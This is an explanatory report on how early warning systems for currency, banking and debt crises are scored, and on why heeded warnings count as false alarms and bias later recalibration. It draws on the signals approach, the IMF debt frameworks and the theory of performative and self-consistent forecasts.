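# Self-negating warnings and how to score crisis alarms that were acted on

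## How crisis alarms are scored

An early warning system for financial crises sounds an alarm when a country's economic data look the way they did before earlier crises. Greece in the late 1990s shows how hard it can be to mark such an alarm right or wrong. In *Early Warning System*, Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000) ranked twenty emerging economies by the danger signs each had shown between January 1996 and June 1997, giving more weight to signs with better track records. On the scale for currency crises, Greece scored 14.27, just under South Korea (14.57) and Thailand (14.63). Both of those countries had crises in 1997–98, while Greece avoided one and had what the three economists call an "orderly devaluation".

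Under the usual scoring, a signal is a false alarm if no crisis follows within a set period, whatever the reason, so the Greek signals count as false alarms. But Greece devalued, which is the kind of correction a warning is supposed to prompt. If it had held its exchange rate, it might have had a crisis like Thailand's, or it might have been fine. The ranking came out in 2000, too late for Greek officials to act on it, so the case only shows what a heeded warning would look like in the record. A warning is self-negating if it causes a response that makes its forecast false, and the record alone doesn't show whether a warning was self-negating or mistaken.

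Interest in early warning systems rose with the currency crises of the 1990s, which struck Europe in 1992–93, Mexico in 1994–95 and East Asia in 1997. *Assessing Financial Vulnerability*, the book by the same three economists that contains the Greek ranking, puts the expected cost of recapitalising the banks after the Asian crisis at 58 percent of GDP in Indonesia and 30 percent in Thailand. In the eighteen months before the Asian crisis, the big credit rating agencies, an obvious source of warnings, downgraded almost none of the countries that suffered most.

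### The signals approach

The method behind the Greek ranking, and behind much later work, is the signals approach of Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*. Anyone who uses it first has to say what a crisis is. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, rebuilt the system at the Federal Reserve with an index of pressure on the currency:

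pressure = % change in the exchange rate − α × % change in foreign reserves

The exchange rate is the price of a dollar (or a German mark) in local money, and α is the ratio of the two series' standard deviations, which keeps the more volatile one from dominating the index. A crisis is a month in which the index is more than 2.5 standard deviations above its mean; Kaminsky and her co-authors had used 3. For Mexico, the rule picks out September 1976, February and December 1982, and December 1994, which match the usual dates for Mexican currency crises. Both depreciation and lost reserves raise the index, so an attack that the central bank repels can still count as a crisis if the bank loses enough reserves.

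The indicators are fifteen monthly series, such as exports, foreign reserves, share prices and the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for price levels at home and abroad). An indicator gives a signal when it crosses its threshold, which is a percentile of the country's own history. If the threshold for a fall in reserves is the worst 10 percent of a country's months, then by Edison's figures a loss of 25 percent over a year is a signal in South Korea and Thailand, but not in Mexico, where larger losses have been more common.

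Finally, scoring an alarm requires a time window. A signal means that a crisis may come within 24 months, a length that Edison describes as somewhat arbitrary. The length matters in cases like Brazil's, where several indicators were signalling in 1997 and the full crisis came in 1999, so a signal from early 1997 could fall inside or outside the window.

With these pieces in place, every month in every country belongs in one of four cells:

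| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | A (hit) | B (false alarm) |
| **No signal** | C (missed crisis) | D (justified silence) |

Statisticians often call the two kinds of mistake Type I and Type II errors. This report avoids those labels because *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) uses "Type I" for a false alarm, while Edison uses it for a missed crisis.

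### What each score rewards

Berg and Pattillo, two economists at the IMF, examined how well someone in late 1996 could have predicted crises with the models then available. For the signals approach, they used Kaminsky's composite, which combines the separate indicators into one estimated probability of a crisis. They counted an alarm whenever that probability was above a threshold, and tested thresholds of 25 percent and 50 percent on 460 monthly observations from May 1995 to December 1997. A crisis followed within 24 months of 122 of these observations. The scores in the table below are calculated from Berg and Pattillo's counts.

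| Score | Formula | Alarm above 25% | Alarm above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | A, B, C, D | 31, 52, 91, 286 | 5, 1, 117, 337 |
| Hit rate | A/(A+C) | 25% | 4% |
| False-alarm rate | B/(B+D) | 15% | 0.3% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | [B/(B+D)] / [A/(A+C)] | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Share of signals followed by a crisis | A/(A+B) | 37% | 83% |
| Usefulness, with θ = 0.5 | min(θ, 1−θ) − L | 0.05 | 0.02 |

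The hit rate is the share of pre-crisis months with a signal. It does not penalize false alarms, so a system that signalled every month would score 100 percent. A strict threshold limits how high the hit rate can be. Edison gives the example of a country with 300 months of data and four crises, which together have 96 pre-crisis months. If only the most extreme 10 percent of readings count as signals, there can be at most 30 signals, so even if every signal were correct, the hit rate would be only 31 percent.

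For that reason Edison also measures the share of crises that had at least one signal beforehand, which ranks the indicators differently. In her enlarged sample of 28 countries, the real exchange rate had the best noise-to-signal ratio but ranked fifteenth on this measure. It produced good signals month after month before some crises, when the currency had been overvalued for a long time, but no signal before many others.

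The false-alarm rate is the share of calm months with a signal, so a system that never signalled would have a perfect score. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is B/(A+B). At the looser cutoff, the false-alarm rate is 15 percent, yet 63 percent of the alarms are false, because calm months far outnumber pre-crisis months.

The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart set their thresholds to minimise it. A ratio of 1 means that signals are as common in calm months as before crises, so the indicator is worthless. When Berg and Pattillo re-estimated the model on data up to April 1995, the ratio was 0.25 for the real exchange rate and 1.63 for the growth of bank deposits. Minimising the ratio favours selective alarms. The stricter alarm in the table has a much lower ratio, 0.07 against 0.61, but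 it missed 96 percent of the pre-crisis months.

The share of signals followed by a crisis shows how likely a crisis is once an alarm has sounded, so alarms that people can trust score higher. This share should be compared with how common crises are. In this sample, 27 percent of all months preceded a crisis, so alarms sounded at random would have been followed by one about 27 percent of the time. A share of 37 percent is better than guessing, but not by much.

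None of these scores includes a view on which mistake is worse. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, ranked indicators by the loss they would cause a policymaker who does have such a view. Deryugina, Guseva and Ponomarenko, in *Exploring the Interplay Between Early Warning Systems’ Usefulness and Basel III Regulation*, write that loss as

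L = θ · C/(A+C) + (1−θ) · B/(B+D)

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on missed crises and 1−θ the weight on false alarms. A policymaker with no indicator at all still has two options. Signalling always means missing nothing and being wrong in every calm month, for a loss of 1−θ. Signalling never means a loss of θ. The smaller of the two is what ignorance costs, and usefulness is whatever the indicator saves compared with it:

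U = min(θ, 1−θ) − L

When a missed crisis and a false alarm weigh the same (θ = 0.5), U is half the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. By this measure the looser alarm in the table beats the stricter one, whereas the noise-to-signal ratio ranks the stricter one higher. If a missed crisis is twice as bad as a false alarm, θ is two thirds. The looser alarm then produces a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for signalling every month. Its usefulness is −0.22, so a policymaker with these preferences would do better to ignore the model and stay permanently on guard.

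### The outcome that nobody observes

All of these scores, including the elaborate ones, are built from the same four counts. Each count depends on whether a crisis happened, and none records whether anyone responded to the alarm. This is awkward because the systems are meant to prompt a response. The stated aim of *Assessing Financial Vulnerability* is to help officials and investors see trouble earlier, which should make it easier to motivate corrective policies that prevent crises. Later work explicitly allows time for a response. In *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis say that a good indicator has to signal early enough for policy measures to take effect, and they cite international guidance that the signal should come at least two to three years before a banking crisis. Deryugina and colleagues drop the last four quarters before each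 crisis from their data because they consider a warning that late to be of little use.

Every country that receives a warning has two possible outcomes, one if somebody responds and one if nobody does. We can observe only one of them. A would-be crisis is a crisis that would occur if nobody responded to the warning. If a response prevents it, it is called an averted crisis.

Suppose a finance ministry responds to a signal and no crisis follows within 24 months. The month of the signal goes into cell B, whether the ministry averted a crisis or none was coming. If the ministry responds and a crisis comes anyway, the month goes into cell A. In that case, the response may have been too weak to stop a crisis that was already coming, or it may have caused the crisis by frightening the markets.

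For some purposes, the observed outcome is the right one to use. An investor who held Greek bonds in 1997 wanted to know whether a crisis was coming, taking into account everything, including what the government was likely to do. If that investor sold because of the signal, the signal was a bad guide. A minister deciding whether to listen to the same warner next time needs to know whether the danger was real. That depends on what would have happened without the devaluation, which the table doesn't show.

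Reinhart and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They note that a vulnerable country, with many indicators signalling, can still escape a crisis through good luck, good policies or an implicit promise of a bail-out, and they count every such escape as an error of the system. A score for the warner should treat the three kinds of escape differently. Good policy counts in the warner's favour if the warning prompted it and a crisis would otherwise have come. A bail-out guarantee that was in place all along did not result from the warning. Luck is harder to judge, because an alarm that means a 37 percent chance of a crisis can be sound even though most such alarms are not followed by one.

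Interpreting a signal as a warning of vulnerability doesn't solve the scoring problem, because the formulas test whether a crisis follows. Edison prefers to describe the systems as a way to find vulnerable countries that need a closer look, though she also calls the difference between this and prediction a matter of semantics and uses the two terms interchangeably. The difference matters when a crisis is averted. If Greece devalues after a signal and stays calm, it may have been vulnerable, but a prediction that it would have a crisis within 24 months was still wrong.

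### Warnings that change the outcome

Berg and Pattillo point out that a warning can make a crisis more or less likely. A warning is self-negating when it leads a country's authorities or creditors to act in ways that avoid the crisis, as they might. For example, a central bank sees its reserves fall past the threshold, raises interest rates and arranges a loan from abroad. If speculators who had been thinking of attacking the currency then leave it alone, the warning is counted as a false alarm.

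A self-fulfilling warning causes the event it forecasts. Berg and Pattillo describe a market so fixed on one variable that a bad reading brings on a crisis that might not otherwise have occurred. Similarly, a rating agency might downgrade a government whose lenders had been content to renew their loans. If the lenders then pull out in fright and the currency collapses, the agency gets credit for a hit, even though no crisis was coming before the downgrade. Scoring by observed outcomes is therefore too harsh on a warner who prevents a crisis and too kind to one who starts it. *Assessing Financial Vulnerability* mentions the argument that rating agencies and the IMF hold back from public warnings for fear of being accused of causing a crisis.

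A conditional warning is a forecast of what will happen if a named action is not taken, such as "unless the government devalues this year, it will run out of reserves within two." If the government devalues, the condition fails, and the forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted. The warning then belongs in none of the table's four cells, and a scorer who follows its wording has to leave it out of the count. The signals of Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart mean that a crisis may occur within 24 months and include no condition about what anyone does in the meantime, so a scorer can put every one of them in the table.

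## How a heeded warning turns a hit into a false alarm

The averted share, q, is the fraction of signalled would-be crises that the response prevents. It mainly determines how much a warner's score falls when people act on the warnings. Nobody can observe q directly, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 country-periods, each covering one country over 24 months, 100 contain a would-be crisis. An early warning system signals 80 of these 100, along with 90 of the 900 calm periods. If nobody responds, the result is 80 hits, 90 false alarms, 20 missed crises and 810 calm periods correctly left without a signal. The noise-to-signal ratio is 0.125, and a crisis follows 47 percent of signals. This system is much better than the one Berg and Pattillo tested, whose looser alarm had a ratio of 0.61.

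Now suppose that governments begin to respond and prevent a share q of the 80 signalled crises. Each averted crisis moves one period from cell A to cell B:

A = 80(1 − q)

B = 90 + 80q

C and D stay at 20 and 810 because the example assumes that governments respond only to signals. It also assumes that no warning or response causes a crisis.

| | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
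| Crises that happen | 100 | 60 | 28 | 20 |
| A (hits) | 80 | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| B (false alarms) | 90 | 130 | 162 | 170 |
| C (missed crises) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| D (justified silences) | 810 | 810 | 810 | 810 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 67% | 29% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 14% | 17% | 17% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.125 | 0.21 | 0.58 | none (hit rate is zero) |
| Share of signals followed by a crisis | 47% | 23.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
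| Usefulness, with θ = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.06 | −0.09 |

The system is equally good in all four columns, with the same indicators, thresholds and 170 signals. From left to right, the number of crises falls from 100 to 20, and every score gets worse.

Because the number of signals stays at 170, the share followed by a crisis falls in a straight line, from P with no response to P(1 − q). The noise-to-signal ratio worsens more slowly. When governments prevent half of the signalled crises, it is still 0.21, better than the 0.25 that Berg and Pattillo measured for the real exchange rate, so a very good system can lose half its hits and still have a respectable ratio.

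The system's measured performance collapses when q is close to 1. At q = 0.95, only about 4 signalled crises remain, alongside the 20 that the system missed. The system signals 17 percent of all periods and 17 percent of the remaining crises, which is no better than sounding alarms at random. At higher values of q, a crisis is less likely after a signal than after no signal. An investor could reasonably treat a signal as good news because it means that a government is about to act, but if a finance minister did the same and stopped acting, the crises would return.

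This pattern occurs with hospital risk scores. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the fall doesn't happen, the model appears to overestimate risk. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that if a model gets worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after hospitals start using it, this may be a sign that it is helping.

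### Two histories with the same table

The table can't be used to estimate q, even roughly, because two quite different histories lead to the counts in the q = 0.5 column. With an estimate of q, the scores would be easy to correct.

| | Good system, half heeded | Weaker system, ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be crises | 100 | 60 |
| Would-be crises with a signal | 80 | 40 |
| Calm periods with a signal | 90 of 900 | 130 of 940 |
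| Averted crises | 40 | 0 |
| Observed A, B, C, D | 40, 130, 20, 810 | 40, 130, 20, 810 |

Shutting down the system would bring 40 more crises in the first history and none in the second, where nobody was using it. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because ten times as many periods would multiply every count by ten. Anywhere from none to all of the 130 false alarms could be averted crises, so the table is consistent with any q from 0 to 0.76. Narrowing that range requires evidence from outside the table, such as who responded and what usually happens to similar countries that don't respond.

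The IMF and the World Bank face this problem with their debt framework for low-income countries, which rates each country's risk of debt distress. Their *Review of the Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2026) reports that every country newly rated as in distress since 2018 had a "High-Risk" rating beforehand. But only about 5 percent of High-Risk ratings were followed by distress within two years, close to the 4.7 percent in the q = 0.9 column. Staff attribute the low share to the framework's role as an early warning system, which gives countries time to find cheap loans and carry out reforms. Of the 16 countries whose latest High-Risk rating reflects problems one to five years away, 15 are carrying out reforms under an IMF programme.

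The formula P(1 − q) shows how much prevention this explanation requires. If half of the High-Risk ratings would have come before distress within two years without a response, responses must have prevented 90 percent of those cases. If the share was one in ten, responses prevented half, and if it was one in twenty, they prevented none. The 15 programmes are evidence that governments responded, but they don't show that distress would otherwise have followed.

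The framework's ten-year horizon also explains part of the 5 percent. A country can get a High-Risk rating for debt trouble expected in year eight, and a two-year test will almost certainly count that rating as a false alarm. Staff acknowledge that judgments about long-term risks have added to the false positives. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes false alarms to the difficulty of prediction, since some governments default on fairly low debts while others carry high debts seemingly indefinitely. Averted crises may well account for some of the near-term false alarms, but they are a poor explanation for the long-term ones.

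The two institutions also worry about the opposite error, which the invented example leaves out: wrongly judging a country's debt unsustainable could cut off its financing and so cause a default. They therefore plan to calibrate a new signal for unsustainable debt to give fewer false positives than the signals for debt stress.

### Which crises are left

A response averts only crises that had a signal, so as more are averted, missed crises make up a larger share of those that still happen. In the example, the system misses 20 percent of would-be crises. These make up 33 percent of the crises that happen at q = 0.5 and 71 percent at q = 0.9. A journalist who checked the 28 crises that remain at q = 0.9 for earlier warnings would find none in 20 cases, and might decide that the system can barely detect crises. This particular distortion does not affect the debt framework for low-income countries.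 It has missed no cases since 2018, so its hit rate would be 100 percent however many crises its warnings averted.

Selection can also reverse the ranking of two indicators. A hypothetical second system signals the 20 crises the first one misses, none of the 80 it catches, and 90 calm periods. With no responses, its noise-to-signal ratio is 0.5, four times as bad as the first system's. If governments follow the first system, with q = 0.9, and don't see the second system's signals, the second system signals 20 of the 28 crises left in the record. Its ratio improves to 0.13 while the first system's worsens to 0.58, so a researcher who compared the two would recommend the second system even though it is worse.

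The eight signalled crises that remain are also unusual, because in each one the government ignored the warning or its response failed. Anyone who studied only these cases would conclude that acting on a signal usually fails.

### Recalibrating on the record

Heeded warnings can damage the alarm itself, as well as its score, when an agency re-estimates its system on data that those warnings have changed. Suppose the agency follows a rule that Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021) propose in *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction* and signals whenever the estimated probability of a crisis is above 1 − μ, where μ is the loss from a missed crisis and 1 − μ is the loss from a false alarm. If μ is 0.8, the loss from a missed crisis is four times the loss from a false alarm, and the threshold is 20 percent.

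At first, a country with the readings that trigger a signal has a 47 percent chance of a crisis, so the agency signals. After 1,000 periods with q = 0.9, the observed frequency of crises following those readings is 4.7 percent. If the agency re-estimates on those periods alone, it will conclude that the readings are harmless and stop signalling. Governments then stop responding, and all 100 would-be crises happen in the next 1,000 periods, compared with 28 in the first 1,000. When the agency re-estimates on the new periods, it gets 47 percent again and brings the alarm back.

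Keeping the old data slows this cycle but doesn't prevent it. If the agency pools the first 1,000 periods, when nobody responded, with 1,000 in which governments did, the estimate is 26 percent and the agency keeps the alarm. After 1,000 more periods with responses, the estimate falls to 19 percent and the agency drops it.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out the general case with medical risk scores in mind. They assume that each new score uses only the latest data. The first score estimates patients' risk when nobody has acted on a score. The second estimates the risk of patients whose doctors have seen the first score and acted on it, and so on. If a higher score leads to a stronger intervention, and a stronger intervention lowers the risk, then each score is a decreasing function h of the one before:

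new score = h(old score)

Only one score stays the same when it is re-estimated under this rule. If the slope of h at that score is −1 or below, the scores never settle (unless they start exactly there) and end up alternating between two values. An alarm that governments either obey or ignore is an extreme case of this. When the response varies gently with the score, the scores can settle. For instance, let q equal the latest estimated probability of a crisis, so that governments try harder when the estimate is higher. Starting from 47 percent, the re-estimates run 25, 35, 30 and 33 percent and settle at 32. That figure is accurate for a country that gets a score of 32 percent and responds accordingly. But the risk if the government does nothing is still 47 percent, so the score understates the benefit of responding.

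Liley and colleagues illustrate the danger with flu. Risk assessments lead to widespread vaccination, flu becomes rarer, and a new assessment based on the vaccinated population makes vaccination seem unnecessary.

Research on financial warning thresholds has dealt with a different source of instability. Sarlin and von Schweinitz took a model of systemic financial crises in 28 countries and re-optimised its threshold every quarter from 2005 to 2009. With μ = 0.8, the best threshold varied between 13 and 28 percent. They found no systematic link between these changes and crises, and attributed the changes to statistical noise. A threshold set in advance at 1 − μ caught 117 of 164 pre-crisis quarters, compared with 104 for the re-optimised threshold, but produced 14 more false alarms.

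Their method doesn't allow for policy responses. The simulations behind it hold the relation between indicators and crises constant, and the case for a fixed threshold depends on unbiased crisis probabilities. In the invented example, the threshold stayed at 20 percent throughout, but the agency went wrong because policy responses had biased the probability it compared with that threshold.

Deryugina and colleagues do account for policy when they consider how Basel III, the international bank rules drawn up after the 2008 crisis, might affect a warning system based on credit growth. They assume that the rules halve the cost of a crisis, so they lower θ, the weight on missed crises, from 0.66 to 0.5, and the system's usefulness rises. This changes the weights in the loss function but not the four counts, so averted crises are still counted as false alarms (B) instead of hits (A). Medical researchers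 have been more alert to the problem. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, which describes a new version of a Scottish risk score, notes that family doctors can already see the previous version and may be acting on it.

Debt frameworks are under pressure to recalibrate in a way that could make this worse. The Finance for Development Lab's *Lifting the hood of the LIC-DSF to revamp its accuracy and transparency* objects that the last review of the low-income framework put avoiding missed crises ahead of avoiding false alarms, which may leave developing countries with less room to invest. A note published by The Commonwealth also calls for the IMF to give more weight to false alarms. Lost investment is a good reason to care about false alarms, but a long list of them is a weaker argument for recalibrating if some were averted crises. In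 the invented example, for a policymaker who thinks a false alarm is twice as bad as a missed crisis (θ = 1/3), the system's usefulness is 0.20 when nobody responds. It falls to −0.02 when q is 0.9, and the policymaker would then switch the system off.

The IMF's *Review of the Debt Sustainability Framework for Market Access Countries* (2021) recommends replacing the framework used for countries that borrow mainly on financial markets, partly because it had limited ability to predict stress. But one purpose of that framework is to identify a country's vulnerability and "steer the member away from such stress". Every country that heeded a warning and avoided stress would have lowered the framework's measured accuracy, though the finding could equally mean that the old tools were poor.

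### When few people listen

All of this matters much less when q is small. q is large only if governments respond to most of the signalled would-be crises and most of the responses work. If governments act in a quarter of cases and 40 percent of those responses succeed, q is only 0.1. The example then has 72 hits and 98 false alarms. The noise-to-signal ratio rises from 0.125 to 0.14, and the share of signals followed by a crisis falls from 47 to 42 percent.

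There are reasons to think governments often don't act on warnings. *Anticipating the Next Crisis*, which the IMF (2009) published in its magazine, points out that nobody can predict the event that sets off a crisis, which makes it hard to persuade policymakers to take preventive measures that are likely to have economic or political drawbacks. The article says there was little incentive for prevention before the 2008 crisis, such as making banks hold more capital, because few people saw how problems with subprime mortgages could spread through lightly regulated investment banks and securitisation vehicles.

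A small q also limits how many false alarms a warner can attribute to successful responses. Suppose a crisis followed 10 percent of a system's signals, and its designers say the figure would have been 47 percent if nobody had responded. By the formula P(1 − q), they are claiming that responses prevented 79 percent of the signalled crises. If governments acted on fewer than 79 percent of the warnings of those crises, the claim is false even if every response worked.

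## Whether a public warning can be both heeded and accurate

The warning systems described so far don't account for how governments will respond. A forecaster who expects a warning to prompt action could instead announce the risk that will remain once officials have responded to the forecast. Economists have argued for about a century over whether such a forecast exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the view that it doesn't to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so make itself wrong.

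### The "impossibility theorem"

*In Defense of Early Warning Signals* (Bussière, 2013) makes the same argument about financial crises. If a model reliably predicts crises, governments will use it to prevent them, and its predictions will then be wrong. Bussière, an economist at the Banque de France, calls this an "impossibility theorem", though the argument is informal and he doesn't accept it as a reason to give up on early warning systems.

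He replies that the argument holds only if governments believe the models. But the models have little credibility, and they lose more as memories of the last crisis fade. Few currency crises followed those of Argentina and Turkey in the early 2000s, so many researchers and institutions moved on, and hardly anyone noticed any signals the models still gave.

Even a government that believes a warning may not act on it. Borrowing reserves, raising interest rates and reforming banks are all expensive, and going to the IMF carries a stigma. Politicians face these drawbacks immediately, while voters never see the crisis that was prevented, so governments often delay reforms until after an election. In 2000, Bussière and Mulder added political variables, such as elections and unstable governments, to a standard warning model and found that they had a significant effect.

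A model might go on predicting well because governments don't believe it, or because acting on its warnings would do them too much political damage. As Bussière admits, neither reason shows how anyone could predict a crisis and also avoid it. In both cases the government doesn't act, and the crisis happens as predicted.

He gets around this by turning the forecast into a conditional warning, which isn't wrong if the government acts and avoids a crisis. In the ideal system he describes, policymakers act as soon as the indicators enter a danger zone, and the model then correctly predicts that there will be no crisis. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that nobody finds out whether the danger zone starts in the right place, because no country stays in it long enough.

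Bussière also works out what the data should look like if governments were acting on the models. Crises would become rarer, the models would fail to explain those that still happened, and the indicators would improve. Some evidence fits this. Countries built up their reserves in the 2000s, and in late 2008 even some with large reserves came under pressure. But he also applied a model he and Mulder had published in 1999, without re-estimating it, to 19 economies in the last months of 2008. The model uses only three variables: the rise in the real exchange rate, the current account deficit, and short-term debt relative to reserves. The correlation between predicted and actual pressure on currencies was about 0.6. One crisis and 19 countries are limited evidence, but the model should have done worse if governments had been heeding these three indicators closely.

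### Forecasts that allow for the response

The impossibility argument treats a forecast as a yes or a no. If the forecast is a probability, there is more room. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, separated private predictions, which a forecaster keeps secret and which therefore change nothing, from public ones. Suppose a forecaster announces a risk F, people respond, and the risk that results is p. The response can be written as a function:

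p = R(F)

A public forecast is accurate if the resulting risk equals the announced one, so that R(F) = F. Such a forecast is self-consistent.

Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices and Simon about election polls, but their result covers any bounded quantity. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain it with a drawing of a square. The announced risk runs along the bottom and the resulting risk up the side, both from 0 to 1, and the two are equal on the diagonal. The response is a line from the left edge to the right edge. If it can be drawn without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a self-consistent forecast. This requires only that the response be continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never causes a jump in the risk.

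For example, suppose that a country has a 60 percent risk of a crisis if nobody responds, and that officials try harder when the announced risk is higher:

p = 0.6(1 − 0.8F)

If the forecaster ignores the response and announces 60 percent, the risk falls to 31 percent. If the forecaster then announces 31 percent, officials relax and the risk rises to 45 percent. The forecast matches the risk when p equals F, which gives p = 0.6/1.48, or about 0.41. If 100 such countries receive a forecast of 41 percent, the warning is both heeded and accurate, because about 41 of them have a crisis and the response averts the other 19 of the 60 would-be crises. The re-estimated score that settled at 32 percent in the previous section was also a self-consistent forecast, which the agency reached by trial and error.

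Like that score, the 41 percent forecast doesn't show how high the risk would be without a response. By the same formula, announcing that a crisis is certain would cut the risk further, to 12 percent, so a forecaster who mainly wants to prevent crises has a reason to exaggerate, at least until officials notice.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster also has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If officials in the example respond only half as strongly as the forecaster expects, so that 0.8 becomes 0.4, the forecast of 41 percent leaves a risk of 50 percent. The accurate forecast would have been 48 percent. In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each mistake, which makes the forecaster's task easier in some settings. If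 enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be busy, an accurate public forecast can exist even though the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, reached a less encouraging result for markets under uncertainty. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

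### When officials act at a threshold

Critics have also attacked the theorem's assumption that people's reactions are continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that the theorem has survived several attacks on its logic, but that some authors think real people's reactions are so rarely continuous that it hardly ever applies. This objection is serious for crisis warnings, because the signals approach relies on thresholds.

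Suppose that officials act only if the announced risk is at least 30 percent, and that action cuts the risk from 60 percent to 5 percent. If the forecaster announces 30 percent or more, officials act and the risk is 5 percent, so the forecast is too high. If the forecaster announces less than 30 percent, officials do nothing and the risk is 60 percent, so the forecast is too low. No forecast can be accurate in this case, because the line in the drawing jumps over the diagonal at 0.3.

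An accurate forecast becomes possible again if officials are unpredictable at the threshold. Let x be the probability that they act when the announced risk is exactly 30 percent. The resulting risk is

0.05x + 0.6(1 − x) = 0.6 − 0.55x

and this equals 0.3 when x is about 0.55. Of 100 countries that receive the forecast, about 55 act and have around 3 crises between them, while the other 45 do nothing and have 27. The total is 30, as announced. But the forecast is accurate only for the group as a whole, since every country in it has a risk of either 5 or 60 percent. It is also accurate only because so many governments fail to act. If all 100 had acted, there would have been 5 crises and the forecast of 30 percent would have looked alarmist.

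Officials have no reason to act in exactly 55 percent of cases. If they acted in 80 percent, the risk after a forecast of 30 percent would be 16 percent, and again no forecast would be accurate. More realistically, the chance of action might rise steeply around the threshold, say from zero at a forecast of 28 percent to certainty at 32 percent. The risk would then vary continuously with the forecast, and a forecast of 30.2 percent would be accurate. But a forecaster who corrected each forecast after seeing the last result would be very unlikely to find it. The risk falls so steeply as the forecast rises, with a slope far beyond the limit of −1 that applied to the re-estimated medical scores, that the forecasts would end up alternating between 60 percent and 5 percent.

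Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that the forecaster can do the randomising instead. The forecaster uses an algorithm whose forecasts stay right on average even if an opponent sees each one before choosing the outcome. After running it for many rounds, the forecaster keeps all the prediction rules it produced and picks one at random for each new case. The average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, even if a small change in the forecast can cause a large change in the response.

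In the threshold example, a forecaster could announce a 30 percent chance of a crisis in about 55 percent of cases and a 29 percent chance in the rest. The average forecast and the frequency of crises would then both be just under 30 percent. But a crisis would follow 5 percent of the forecasts of 30 percent and 60 percent of the forecasts of 29 percent. Perdomo warns that forecasts of this kind can be poor, and proves that a forecast can pass every calibration test he considers and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

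### A forecaster and a central bank

In these examples officials follow a fixed rule. If they are also trying to work out what the forecaster knows, there may be no stable arrangement at all, even when every response is smooth. Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, shows this with a central bank that wants to keep inflation steady and sets its policy by a private forecast. Inflation is

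π = s + u + ε

where s is inflationary pressure that only the forecaster can see, u is the effect of the bank's policy, and ε is noise that nobody can predict. The bank leans against the forecast f by setting u = −λf, where λ measures how strongly it reacts. The forecaster wants the smallest possible squared error, and so announces the inflation to expect given s and the bank's rule:

f = s − λf, which gives f = s/(1 + λ)

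If we write the forecast as f = a·s, then a = 1/(1 + λ). When the bank acts more strongly to counter the forecast, λ is larger and the forecast reflects a smaller fraction of the pressure.

The bank wants to cancel the pressure exactly, with u = −s. It can't see s, but if it knows a, it can recover s as f/a. Its best policy is therefore u = −f/a, which means λ = 1/a. But if a = 1/(1 + λ), then 1/a = 1 + λ, so the bank would need λ = 1 + λ, which no number satisfies.

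Suppose inflationary pressure is 4 percentage points. If the bank doesn't react, the correct forecast is 4. Once the bank starts to offset forecasts one for one, a forecast of 4 brings inflation to zero. The forecaster learns to announce 2, which is correct as long as the bank lowers inflation by only 2 points. But the bank then works out that a forecast of 2 means a pressure of 4, and doubles its reaction. Inflation is zero again, and the forecaster cuts the forecast to 1.33. This continues indefinitely, with the bank reacting more strongly and the forecast shrinking each time.

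The bank could stop this by fixing λ at a very high value. With λ = 99, only a hundredth of the pressure would reach inflation. But a careless error of 0.1 in the forecast would move policy by 9.9 points. Woodford finds this unattractive because it gives the forecaster extreme power over the economy and relies on the forecaster having no reason to use it.

The bank would do much better if it could see s directly. In this model s is the inflation to expect if the bank does nothing, so the forecaster could solve the problem by announcing s, which is the kind of conditional forecast Bussière recommends. But a forecaster rewarded for matching actual inflation has no reason to announce s, because the bank will act on it and the forecast will look wrong.

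Woodford's lesson for choosing which indicators to watch is that those reflecting the causes of inflation, whether or not anyone expects it, keep their meaning when the central bank responds. An indicator that reflects people's expectations may have predicted inflation very well in the past, but once people expect the bank to respond, they expect less inflation and the indicator no longer shows the pressure. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, extended the argument and concluded that a central bank shouldn't tie its policy mechanically to private forecasts, though it can still learn from them.

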